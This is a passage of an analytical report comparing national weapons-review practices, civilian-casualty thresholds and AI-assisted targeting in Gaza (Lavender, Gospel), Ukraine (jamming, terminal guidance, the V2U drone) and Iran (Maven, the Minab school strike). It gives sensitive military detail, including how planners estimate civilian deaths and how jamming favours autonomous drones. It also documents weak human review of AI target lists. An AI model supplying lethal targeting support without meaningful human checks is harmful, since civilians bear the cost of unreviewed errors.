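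The number of uniformed lawyers has not fallen in the same way. Defense One's *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026) reports that the Air Force had 1,236 uniformed lawyers, about nine more than a year earlier, and the Navy had about 1,030, up from about 1,000. The number of civilian lawyers fell from 1,022 to 996 in the Air Force and from about 700 to 550 in the Navy. The Army gave no figures. These totals overstate how many lawyers are available for military work, because the administration also approved temporarily assigning more than 600 military lawyers as immigration judges. No service has published how many of its lawyers review weapons.

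Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force in early 2025, calling them "roadblocks". His Department of War memo *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (March 2026) recommended that uniformed lawyers handle the law of armed conflict and civilian general counsels handle acquisition. A weapons review applies the law of armed conflict to an acquisition, and the memo does not assign it to either group. Defense One notes that the services' general counsels are political appointees, whereas a board of officers must recommend the top uniformed lawyers. Giving these reviews to the general counsels could therefore make it easier for a defence secretary to get the answer he wants, but there is no evidence yet that the reviews have been moved.

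Hegseth has also tried to shorten approvals for particular weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, describes a November 2026 memo meant to reform the slow process for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones. Many of these weapons would be exempt from the senior review anyway, because they are used under supervision to defend against equipment. By contrast, the Senate draft of the defence act would write the senior review into law and create a register of failures and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association.

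Figures on reviewer numbers are scarce for the other five states. Britain's 2025 defence review called for the Ministry of Defence to cut civil service costs by at least 10% by 2030, without specifying how many reviewer jobs would be cut. France planned about 300 staff by 2026 for its new defence AI agency, but the agency mostly builds AI rather than assessing it.

### Tradition, treaty membership or capacity

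Whether a state has joined Additional Protocol I is a poor guide to how much it publishes about its weapons reviews. The United States has published the most detailed rules but never ratified the protocol, while Russia and China are parties and publish the least. Russia and China may conduct strict reviews in secret, but outsiders could not tell whether the treaty was the reason.

The United States and Sweden both set up weapons reviews in 1974, so the idea was hardly distinctive to the United States. Still, the American system's written steps and large staff of lawyers fit American legalism quite well, and no treaty required the Pentagon to start. France created an ethics committee and Britain an ethics panel, although the French state talks about the dignity of its soldiers and British military ethics are more practical.

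Bureaucratic capacity limits what reviewers can do, because an office with too few people can't examine an update, whatever its country's ethical tradition. But capacity doesn't explain whether a government uses the people it has. China has Party committees inside its arms companies and could presumably put lawyers there as well. In the United States, the test office lost most of its civilian posts on one defence secretary's order. That cut, like the changes in American voting and policy, points to the influence of the government of the day.

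## Targeting rules and the number of civilian deaths they accept

Officers, not the reviewers who approved the bomb, decide for each strike what it may hit and how many nearby civilians may die, under rules of engagement. Most of these rules are secret, but retired officers, released documents and leaks have revealed how many civilian deaths some of them allow.

A civilian-casualty threshold is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval or may not go ahead. American forces called theirs the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. The law of proportionality gives no figure, so the threshold is the closest measure of how much civilian harm an army accepts. If ethical traditions shape targeting, thresholds should differ between armies and stay fairly stable within each.

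### How planners estimate deaths

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) and its later versions describe the American method. Planners confirm that the target is lawful and check for places that forces must not hit, such as hospitals. They look up how far a bomb's blast and fragments can hurt people, and draw a circle of that radius around the aim point. If there are homes inside it, they try a smaller bomb, a delayed fuse, another angle or another time of day. If homes are still at risk, they estimate how many people will be inside and how many of them will die.

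Suppose a militia commander sleeps in a house beside a block of flats. The bomb's radius covers 600 square metres of the flats, where planners expect four people per 100 square metres at night. If they expect half of those people to die, the estimate is

600 ÷ 100 × 4 × 0.5 = 12 deaths

At midday, with one person per 100 square metres, the estimate falls to 3. The table applies five reported thresholds to both versions of this invented strike.

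| Threshold | At night (12 expected deaths) | At midday (3 expected deaths) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Iraq, 2003: 30 | Commander may approve | Commander may approve |
| United States, most Islamic State targets before the rules loosened: 0 | Needs higher approval | Needs higher approval |
| United States, some areas of Iraq and Syria, April 2016: 10 | Needs higher approval | Commander may approve |
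| Israel, some strikes in earlier Gaza wars: 5 | Needs higher approval | Commander may approve |
| Israel, from 7 October 2023: 20 | Commander may approve | Commander may approve |

A strike above the American threshold was still possible, but according to Defense Daily, the officer in charge had to appeal to someone more senior, who could be the regional commander, the defence secretary or the president. A strike below the threshold still had to be proportionate. The threshold is therefore the amount of harm a commander may accept without a superior's approval, which can be much less than the army will ultimately accept.

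Estimates of civilian deaths are rough. Marc Garlasco, who helped choose the Pentagon's targets in Iraq in 2003, told Defense Daily that his team had used old census figures and that the Pentagon did not compare predicted deaths with actual ones. If strikes killed twice as many people as planners predicted, a threshold of 10 civilian deaths would allow 20. An army can also loosen its rule without changing the threshold, by assuming that more residents have left or by counting more of those who remain as fighters.

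### American thresholds since 2001

On 7 October 2001, the first day of the American war in Afghanistan, a drone crew watched the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leave his house with four other men. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who ran the drone operations cell at the time, told Defense Daily that a military lawyer at US Central Command refused to approve the strike because nobody could prove that the four men weren't civilians. Omar drove away, and American forces never caught him.

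Some months later, Central Command held a conference to agree in advance on limits for civilian deaths. With a limit of six, a commander could tell a doubtful lawyer that four deaths were acceptable and proceed. By Gersten's account, the threshold began partly as a way to stop lawyers from blocking strikes. It therefore does not simply reflect American ethics.

For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any strike expected to cause more than 30 civilian casualties, according to Human Rights Watch's *Off Target* (2003). Officials briefed President Bush on 24 to 28 targets with high casualty estimates, and forces struck 20 of them. Garlasco put the cut-off at 30 expected deaths, so a strike expected to kill 29 civilians needed no special permission. A passage from a book by Andrew Cockburn, in Business Insider's *After the Iraq invasion, the Pentagon thought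 it was worth killing*, says commanders asked for this permission at least 50 times and were never refused.

The threshold may still have saved lives. A Central Command official told Human Rights Watch that planners had dropped or altered many risky strikes while drawing up the list, so the officials who approved every strike they saw may not have seen the riskiest ones.

American forces began bombing Islamic State in 2014, and the threshold for most targets was at first zero. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes a military report that recorded the standard for a strike at Hatra, in Iraq, as "NCV = 0" and found that the strike had violated it. Limits also varied with the target's importance. Gersten said that the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, while the limit for Osama bin Laden would have been 30.

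By April 2016, commanders in the air war against ISIS could risk up to 10 civilian casualties in some areas, according to Military Times' *New rules allow more civilian casualties in air war against ISIS* (2016). Gersten, by then a senior officer in the campaign, recalled waking General Lloyd Austin at night to ask for a limit of 15, which Austin approved every time.

During the same period, the limit for American forces in Afghanistan was zero civilian deaths, according to an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2017), because such deaths damaged relations with the Afghan government. The same army, with the same tradition and lawyers, thus accepted different numbers of deaths in two simultaneous wars, a difference the article attributed to politics.

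The Pentagon removed the thresholds for civilian deaths from its doctrine in 2018, telling Defense Daily that they had been neither effective nor useful. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, thought that the limit of zero civilian deaths had gone far beyond what the law required and had given Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, argued that civilians fared better when the limit was low. Both men treated the zero limit as a constraint that discouraged strikes the law would have allowed.

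### Israel's orders after 7 October 2023

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, with Hamas gunmen still inside Israel, Israel's military leadership issued an order that let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike on a wide range of targets. This account comes from a New York Times investigation led by Kingsley (2024), *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, which drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials.

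According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the findings, officers in earlier wars with Hamas could often strike only if they expected no civilian deaths. Sometimes they could risk up to five, and on rare occasions ten. Dawn reported that the army also removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger. A daily limit matters because a limit on each strike doesn't restrict the number of strikes. Fifty strikes with 12 expected deaths each would all fall under a threshold of 20, but their combined expected toll would be 600 deaths.

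The newspaper found that, on a few occasions, senior commanders approved strikes on Hamas leaders that they knew would endanger more than 100 civilians. From November 2023, the army tightened some rules, halving the number of civilians officers could endanger when they struck low-ranking militants who posed no imminent threat.

The IDF acknowledged to the newspaper that its rules had changed after 7 October, but said its forces had consistently followed the law. It called the war unprecedented and pointed to Hamas's practice of hiding among civilians and in tunnels. A senior officer, speaking anonymously, explained that commanders had believed Israel's existence was in danger.

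Israel's army taught purity of arms both on 6 October and on 7 October, so the teaching can't explain the jump in the number of civilian deaths it accepted. The Kasher–Yadlin ranking, which puts soldiers' lives above those of some civilians, doesn't explain it either, because air strikes on Gaza exposed few soldiers to danger. The officer's explanation fits the timing much better.

The published numbers may also understate the change. The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* notes that the army relied on contested methods to estimate the risk to civilians. If those methods undercounted the people in a building, a strike expected to stay within the limit of 20 civilian deaths could kill far more.

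### British and French strikes against Islamic State

Britain and France bombed Islamic State in the same coalition as the United States, which makes them good cases for comparison. All three could estimate deaths in much the same way, because the 2015 version of the American instruction allowed commands to share it with allies for combined operations (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015).

Neither Britain nor France has published a threshold for civilian deaths in the campaign. The Ministry of Defence says British strikes killed or injured 4,315 enemy fighters between September 2014 and January 2019 and killed one civilian, whose motorbike crossed a target area in Syria. Airwars doubted the civilian figure because the campaign was fought partly in crowded cities, and a coalition source told the BBC in 2018 that British strikes had killed civilians on several occasions.

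The ministry's figure may reflect its standard of proof more than how careful its pilots were. The Pentagon counts a death if it was "more likely than not" that an American strike caused it, while critics say Britain's ministry has demanded much firmer evidence. Investigators can seldom get such evidence from the air when a building has collapsed on the people inside.

The French armed forces' doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), describes damage estimation in its joint doctrine as "a decision-support tool, rather than a restrictive framework". A commander who follows this doctrine must consider the estimate but need not stop at a particular number. France acknowledged no civilian deaths from its own strikes during the campaign.

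In 2019 Colonel François-Régis Legrier, who had commanded French artillery in the coalition, wrote that the coalition had prolonged a battle in eastern Syria and caused needless destruction because it would not risk its own ground troops. The journal that published his article withdrew it from its website, and the French defence ministry considered punishing him. His criticism was close to Walzer's argument that soldiers should accept danger to spare civilians, but all the coalition's members shared the policy, so it was not distinctively French.

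Outsiders can't easily compare what each ally's aircraft did. The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* explains that the coalition treats every civilian death as the result of its members' combined actions and does not attribute deaths to individual nations. If one ally had been consistently more careful than the others, the coalition's published figures would not show it.

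### What can be inferred about Russia and China

Russia's operational rules are secret, but its conduct in Syria gives some indication of them. UN investigators concluded that a Russian aircraft bombed a market in Maarat al-Numan in July 2019, killing at least 43 civilians. Russia denied this. Russian crews also dropped many unguided bombs in Syria. Such bombs may land far from their targets, so a precise estimate of the deaths a strike will cause is almost meaningless.

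Russian forces may have had no threshold for civilian deaths, a high one, or one that commanders ignored. Their conduct alone is not enough to tell which, and each would suggest a different problem. A stricter written threshold would help only if commanders were following the existing one.

China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so there is even less recent conduct from which to infer its targeting rules. Its regulations on joint operations are unpublished, and the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* finds that China has not formalised principles for military AI as the United States and Britain have. Politically sensitive strikes plausibly need senior approval, since the Party insists on command of the military. But such a rule could concern foreign embassies or the risk of escalation, and might not depend on expected civilian deaths.

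### American changes in 2025 and 2026

An army can loosen its rules by letting lower-ranking officers approve strikes, even if it sets no numerical threshold for civilian deaths. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* reports that the second Trump administration gave commanders more freedom to order air strikes without White House or Pentagon approval. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that the administration had lowered the rank needed to approve lethal force and widened the categories of people and things forces could target. Hegseth promised generals and admirals "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement".

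Some military lawyers had wanted looser rules for years. In 2021 Lieutenant General Charles Pede, then the Army's top lawyer, warned that two decades of counterterrorism had taught officers to treat restrictive policy as if it were law. His argument has some force, because troops following rules designed for drone strikes on a few militants might lose a battle against a large army. If he is right, much American restraint came from fighting counterterrorism campaigns.

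Hegseth also cut the staff of the offices that helped commanders avoid civilian deaths. General Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that these offices began under the first Trump administration. Biden's Pentagon expanded them in 2022 under a plan with 133 actions. The staff mapped where civilians lived, studied past mistakes and sometimes argued against proposed strikes.

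In early 2025 Hegseth asked the military's main commands how much of the civilian-protection programme to cut. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, reports that nine commanders chose the option that kept the most staff, and two asked to keep the whole programme. The programme still shrank from just under 200 people to about two dozen. Central Command, which wanted to keep 16 staff, had one when the war with Iran began in 2026. The programme's separate training and research centre went from 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept (2026), and was developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

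The officers' resistance is some of the better evidence that an army can keep a value its political leaders reject. But Central Command defended the programme mainly because it made strikes more accurate and "more lethal", which is a much stronger reason to avoid bombing the wrong building than to protect civilians near the intended target.

The Pentagon made these cuts without changing its written policy. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that Hegseth had announced no decision on the programme by April 2026, though his department had already stopped funding the programme's database and lost or reassigned many of its staff. The Inspector General warned that the department might no longer comply with its own instruction on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security said the department was already breaking the law. That month, the Pentagon's policy chief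 proposed restoring 70 full-time posts.

The department's language about values didn't change much either. In its report on 2025, it counts 153 civilians killed, all in three air strikes in Yemen, and calls efforts to reduce such harm "a direct reflection of U.S. values". The count leaves out people killed in strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The report doesn't include how many deaths planners expected in Yemen, so readers can't tell whether commanders accepted a high estimate or relied on one that was too low.

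Military lawyers lost influence too. Hegseth fired the services' top lawyers in 2025 and set up a standing panel in May 2026 to review the whole military legal system. Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* (2026) quotes his assurance that the review was not meant to diminish the lawyers' role. It also quotes Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer, who had heard from serving colleagues that nobody was asking for their views on the legal opinions behind the Iran war. By Lepper's account, military lawyers now have less say than the one who stopped the strike on Mullah Omar in 2001.

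In September 2026, a group of American allies met at NATO headquarters to discuss protecting civilians in war, but the United States, which had co-founded the effort, sent no delegation (Allam and Rose, 2026, *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians*).

### Changes within one army and differences between armies

The known American threshold for civilian deaths fell from 30 in 2003 to zero for most Islamic State targets, then rose to 10 in some areas. Israel's rose within a day from between zero and five in most earlier strikes to 20. The two armies' limits overlap so much that either could be called stricter, depending on the year chosen.

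The American limit of 30 civilian deaths applied to strikes on Iraq's leaders, while Israeli officers could risk 20 civilians to kill an ordinary fighter, so the two numbers aren't perfectly comparable. Comparing only strikes on low-ranking targets is fairer, and before October 2023 both armies often allowed no expected civilian deaths in these, despite their different traditions. The largest difference appeared when Israel changed its rule.

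Someone who thinks tradition matters could reply that these wars posed different dangers, and that tradition affects how an army responds to danger. The American response in October 2001 is a rough test of this. Less than four weeks after attacks that killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, a lawyer stopped American forces from killing an enemy leader because of four bystanders. Israel raised its limit to 20 civilian deaths within hours of the Hamas attack. American legalism could explain the difference, but so could the fact that no Taliban force was fighting inside the United States. The American restraint also didn't last. Within months commanders had a numerical limit that let them overrule such objections, and within two years the limit was 30.

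Armies also sometimes tighten their rules during a war. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal restricted air strikes on Afghan homes because he thought civilian deaths were turning the population against NATO. The restriction came from a new strategy, without any change in American ethics since the previous year.

### National caveats

The best evidence for national differences is in caveats, the limits a government puts on its own forces in a coalition. Many governments post an officer, known as the red-card holder, to coalition headquarters to refuse targets on their behalf. During NATO's 1999 air war over Kosovo, France vetoed some targets, and President Jacques Chirac later took credit for the survival of bridges in Belgrade. In Iraq in 2003, Australian pilots reportedly called off dozens of attacks because what they saw did not match their briefings.

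Governments sometimes drop their caveats quickly. France bombed Islamic State only in Iraq until September 2015, and Britain did the same until Parliament voted that December to extend the strikes to Syria. The vote came less than three weeks after Islamic State killed 130 people in Paris. The threat from Islamic State and alliance politics explain Britain's change better than any shift in its ethics.

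Other limits outlast the governments that set them, as we would expect if they came from a lasting tradition. Germany kept most of its troops in the north of Afghanistan under three successive governing coalitions, and memories of the Second World War plausibly made German politicians of all parties wary of combat. But this limit covered where Germans fought, not how many civilian deaths they would accept. In September 2009, a German colonel called in American jets against two stolen fuel tankers near Kunduz, and the bombs killed around 100 people, many of them civilians.

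A red card also may not save anyone, because a coalition can send another country's aircraft to the same target. The government that refuses can keep its principles without hindering the war effort much, so a caveat is weaker evidence of restraint than a rule that prevents the strike. A red card also depends on good information. Dutch officers could have refused a 2015 strike on a bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, but the planners expected no civilian deaths. The explosives inside blew up and killed at least 70 people.

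Britain and France joined the treaties banning cluster bombs and anti-personnel mines, and have stayed in them through many changes of government. The United States, Russia, China and Israel have joined neither treaty. These weapons are useful against massed troops, so giving them up is a real constraint. Public revulsion in Britain and France at the injuries, and perhaps the just war tradition behind it, may have helped persuade both governments to join.

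The treaties themselves can explain why later governments stayed in them. Neither country has had an invading army at its border since joining, while states closer to Russia have reconsidered. In 2025 Lithuania left the cluster-bomb treaty, and Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Finland and Poland began leaving the mine treaty.

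## How the rules held up in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran

Lithuania and Finland began leaving weapons treaties because they feared a war. Israel, Russia and the United States have used AI for targeting in wars, so their conduct can show whether forces keep to a stated limit when it makes fighting harder. All three governments say that people stay in control. To test that claim, we need to know what the person did before each strike, how long they took, and whether anyone checked the result.

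### Gaza: Gospel and Lavender

Israel's army used two main decision-support systems in Gaza. Gospel recommends buildings and other sites to bomb, while Lavender rates people. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by US Air Force officer Patricia Brennan, notes that Israel has used such systems for years.

Gospel solved the IDF's shortage of targets in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, who led the IDF until January 2023, said in an interview that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year there, and that the new system produced 100 in a day. Before Gospel, a months-long bombing campaign in Gaza would have run out of approved targets, a limit that nobody had intended as a moral rule.

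Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war said the software scored Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely each was to belong to an armed group. It was trained on data about known militants and checked for features such as being in a chat group with one of them or changing phones often. In the first weeks of the war, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The number varied with the cutoff score officers chose.

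An officer still had to approve each person as a target. One told the magazine that he spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that he added nothing except "a stamp of approval". At that rate, one officer could review 37,000 names in about five 40-hour weeks, compared with almost 18 years if he spent an hour on each.

According to the officers, the army approved this use of Lavender after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90% of them correct. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly marked. Checking that the target was male would catch the error when a militant had given his phone to his wife, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. It would miss a rescue worker whose movements resembled a fighter's, or a man who shared a fighter's nickname.

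The IDF disputed this account. It said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives", and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces may attack. It also said analysts must examine every target independently.

This dispute is partly about wording, since a database that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants could fit both descriptions. The Guardian found a recording of a February 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a tool that did roughly this. He said the army had used it in Gaza in 2021 and that people made the decisions. The lecture makes the army's broad denial hard to accept, but it doesn't show how carefully officers checked the names after October 2023.

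Later investigations support the officers on some points. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that the army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one when the war began. A soldier told the newspaper that some poorly trained troops attacked people without confirming the predictions. The New York Times investigation led by Kingsley found that the army used up much of its vetted target list within days, then adopted an unproven AI system on a vast scale. These reports also rely largely on anonymous soldiers, but different reporters interviewed them, and the IDF has acknowledged that it loosened its rules on civilian deaths.

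In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on an Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so named fighters made up about 17% of the total. The IDF said the figures were wrong. The database leaves out fighters whom Israel could not name, so the true share was probably higher. It also doesn't record which strikes software proposed, so it can't show how many deaths Lavender contributed to.

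The officers' account conflicts with the ethics that Kasher and Yadlin wrote for the IDF. The officers said that aircraft routinely bombed suspects at home, where the doctrine offers little justification for heavy civilian losses. The doctrine also requires a thorough search for contrary evidence before soldiers kill someone who is only presumed to be still involved, and a twenty-second check doesn't meet that requirement. Since the army never clearly made the doctrine binding, officers may not have broken any order by ignoring it. If so, Israel's most detailed ethical text on targeting did not restrain the strikes for which it urged the most care.

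### Ukraine: why jamming rewards autonomy

In Ukraine the pressure on human control came from radio engineering. A pilot usually flies a small attack drone by radio, sending commands to it and watching the video it sends back. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies. In open air, a signal weakens with the square of the distance, so for a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter:

noise ÷ command signal = (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²

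If the drone is 5 km from its pilot and 500 metres from the jammer, the noise reaching it is 100 times as strong as the commands. At 100 metres from the jammer, the noise is 2,500 times as strong. Radios that hop between frequencies can resist some of the jamming. But troops mount jammers on the vehicles they want to protect, so the pilot is most likely to lose contact with the drone just before it hits. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated in early 2025 that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's pilot-guided attack drones failed to reach their targets, for several reasons including jamming.

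Terminal guidance helps a drone hit its target after it loses its link to the pilot. The pilot marks a truck on the screen while the link still works, and the drone's software then uses the camera to track the truck and steer towards it. At 100 km/h, the drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that such autonomy raised the success rate from between 10% and 20% to around 70% or 80%. An increase from 15% to 75% would cut the average number of drones needed per hit from nearly seven to between one and two.

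A drone with only terminal guidance is not an autonomous weapon, because a person still selects the target. But the pilot can no longer call off the attack if someone climbs out of the truck to surrender. For most military targets, this seems a small loss compared with saving five drones, which helps explain why both armies adopted the method regardless of their views on machines killing people.

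### Russian drones that may choose their own targets

Russian engineers appear to have gone further. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency published an analysis of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could search for and select targets by itself. The drone carried a small computer with an Nvidia processor and navigated by comparing the ground below with stored images. Cutting its link to a pilot or jamming its satellite navigation would not necessarily stop it.

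The wreckage of a drone can show that it had enough computing power to choose a target, but not which functions the crew had switched on. Ukraine also has an interest in making Russian weapons look sinister. Russia has not published the crews' orders, so nobody outside its forces can say whether a person approved each attack. If nobody did, the last human decision was to launch the drone towards a particular area, and how long that decision took is unknown.

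Russia's stated limits held up in wartime largely because they restricted very little. Even a weapon that selected targets entirely on its own would not clearly violate Russian policy, which counts limits on where and when a weapon can operate as a form of human control.

### Ukraine under the same pressure

Ukraine is a useful comparison with Russia because both armies face the same jamming, but Ukraine says it is fighting for European democracy while Russia's church calls the invasion a holy war. If those values determined how far each army automated its weapons, we would expect Ukraine to have kept people in control where Russia did not.

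The evidence for such a difference is thin. In early 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous attack drones were "a logical and inevitable next step". That October, New Scientist reported that the Ukrainian company Saker said its drones had already attacked on a small scale without human oversight. If so, Ukraine's first such attacks came more than a year before the V2U became public. Saker had a commercial interest in making the claim, and no independent observer confirmed it.

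By 2026 at least some Ukrainian companies were more cautious. A drone developer named Matviyuk told Air Force Times that automatic targeting caught less than half of the available targets, "because they are all still camouflaged". He and other Ukrainian manufacturers considered the risk to civilians too high to let software make the final decision to strike. This moral objection depends on the software's technical limits, and would be much weaker if software could see through camouflage nets and reliably recognise civilians.

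The threat explanation fits this pattern better than tradition does. Terminal guidance gave both armies most of the military benefit while a person still chose the target. Letting software also choose targets adds less as long as it fails to detect half of them. Both armies therefore had practical reasons to keep pilots at first and replace them later.

Armies can also counter jamming without autonomy. From 2024 Russian units, and then Ukrainian ones, used many drones that trail a thin optical fibre back to the pilot. No radio jammer can cut that connection, and the pilot sees the target until impact. The fibre adds weight and limits the drone's range, often to 10 to 20 km. An army that cared greatly about human control could use fibre drones wherever they reached and autonomous drones only beyond that range. Neither side has announced such a rule, and units on both sides seem to use whatever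 works on their part of the front.

A rule that requires human control protects civilians only if the person in control is willing to spare them. The worst documented use of small drones against civilians in the Ukraine war involved no autonomy, and a person controlled each attack. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone crews had killed almost 150 civilians in and around Kherson since the previous July, and concluded that the attacks were murder as a crime against humanity. The pilots watched their victims through cameras, and Russian channels posted some of the videos. Russia denies targeting civilians. The attacks violated both humanitarian law and the Russian church's own teaching of 2000.

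### Iran: Maven and the pace of the American strikes

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American planners relied on the Maven Smart System, a decision-support program made by Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It then suggested which unit should strike a target and with which munition. Anthropic's language model Claude, part of the system since late 2024, helped commanders list targets of a given kind, such as missile batteries, and rank them by importance. After an attack, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

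American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, and more than 13,000 in 38 days, about one every four minutes. Maven supported almost all of the strikes, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus.

The human step was an officer's review of each target. Planners had prepared many of the targets long before the war, so the pace of the strikes reveals less about the quality of that review than it seems to. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that Central Command keeps a target list compiled over decades and that military lawyers examine it. Reviewers are then supposed to confirm each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 125 people one eight-hour shift, which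 a large headquarters could manage.

Targets that emerge during the fighting leave officers less time to examine them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI could turn processes that had taken hours or days into seconds, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He was describing the sifting of data, so his remark doesn't show that officers approved strikes in seconds. But no official figure shows how long they spent on each target, so the claim that they examined every one properly is as hard to check as Israel's. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control, Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

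Targets eventually ran short, as they had in Gaza. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Cooper reportedly told Washington by July that the list was mostly exhausted. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for military victory. If he is right, faster targeting did not bring the strategic benefit that might have justified weaker checks.

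### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, more than 120 of them children, while Iranian officials say more than 175 people died. Amnesty found that guided weapons also hit 12 structures in the Revolutionary Guard compound next door.

The school building had once been part of the base. Satellite images showed that by 2026 it had new walls and its own entrance, and the school even appeared in Iranian business listings. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an American analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019, but that nobody planning the strike saw the note because the military's systems did not share it.

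Reviewers were meant to catch such mistakes. Albergotti reports that reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally ask for a software comparison of old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did in this case. A reviewer with a recent photograph and an outdated file would have had little reason to suspect that the building was no longer military, so spending longer on the same file might not have helped. Minab therefore differs from the errors that officers described in Gaza, where the main problem was that officers barely checked the targets.

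Whether AI contributed is disputed. American officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed human error instead. Albergotti's sources agreed, and he argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since an internet search would have found the school. Klare also reports that human error was the most likely cause, but says that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the site had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate supervision. Both accounts could be partly right, because a person can enter bad data years before software quickly adds it to a strike plan.

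Software would not necessarily have been more accurate either. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old for this technology and concern recognising objects in images, whereas the error at Minab was about what a known building was used for.

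Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm in their AI tools, "so they don't get them". What militaries ask for is a useful test of their values that doesn't depend on secret orders. A purchaser who cared about schools could require Maven to search public records for signs of civilian use, and to withhold a target until someone had resolved any conflict the search found. The technology to do this existed in 2026, and requiring it would have been a real constraint because it would have slowed some strikes.

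### Official findings on Minab

In March two officials told reporters that the American investigation had made a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The government has not publicly accepted that finding. In May Cooper called the investigation "complex" because, he said, the school was on an active cruise-missile base. In June Trump said, "I don't think it was us." *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that more than two dozen senators asked for the findings in July, and that a Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing. That month CNN reported that the military had delayed its intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The findings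 were still secret in late November.

Lack of information can't explain all of the delay. An official told the Associated Press that the military almost immediately had evidence that the site of the school had been hit (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

In September a fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and Lamerd. At Lamerd, missiles scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes, killing 22 civilians. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission believed the school at Minab was the intended point of impact and was not hit by a stray missile. The White House dismissed the report, and Central Command denied responsibility for Lamerd. The mission's findings are not legally binding.

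Planners relying on the outdated file could have deliberately aimed at the school building, believing it was a barracks. Hegseth's defence that "we never target civilians" may then be true of their intentions, but it doesn't address the legal complaint. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that American forces had to take all feasible precautions and clearly had not, so the attack was more than "a blameless mistake". That argument is strong, given the information publicly available about the school.

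The strike probably broke none of the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons, because people had approved the target. According to the commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike causes grave civilian harm. American forces hit about 12,000 more targets over the next 37 days while the cause of the error was still under investigation.

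### The three states without a comparable test

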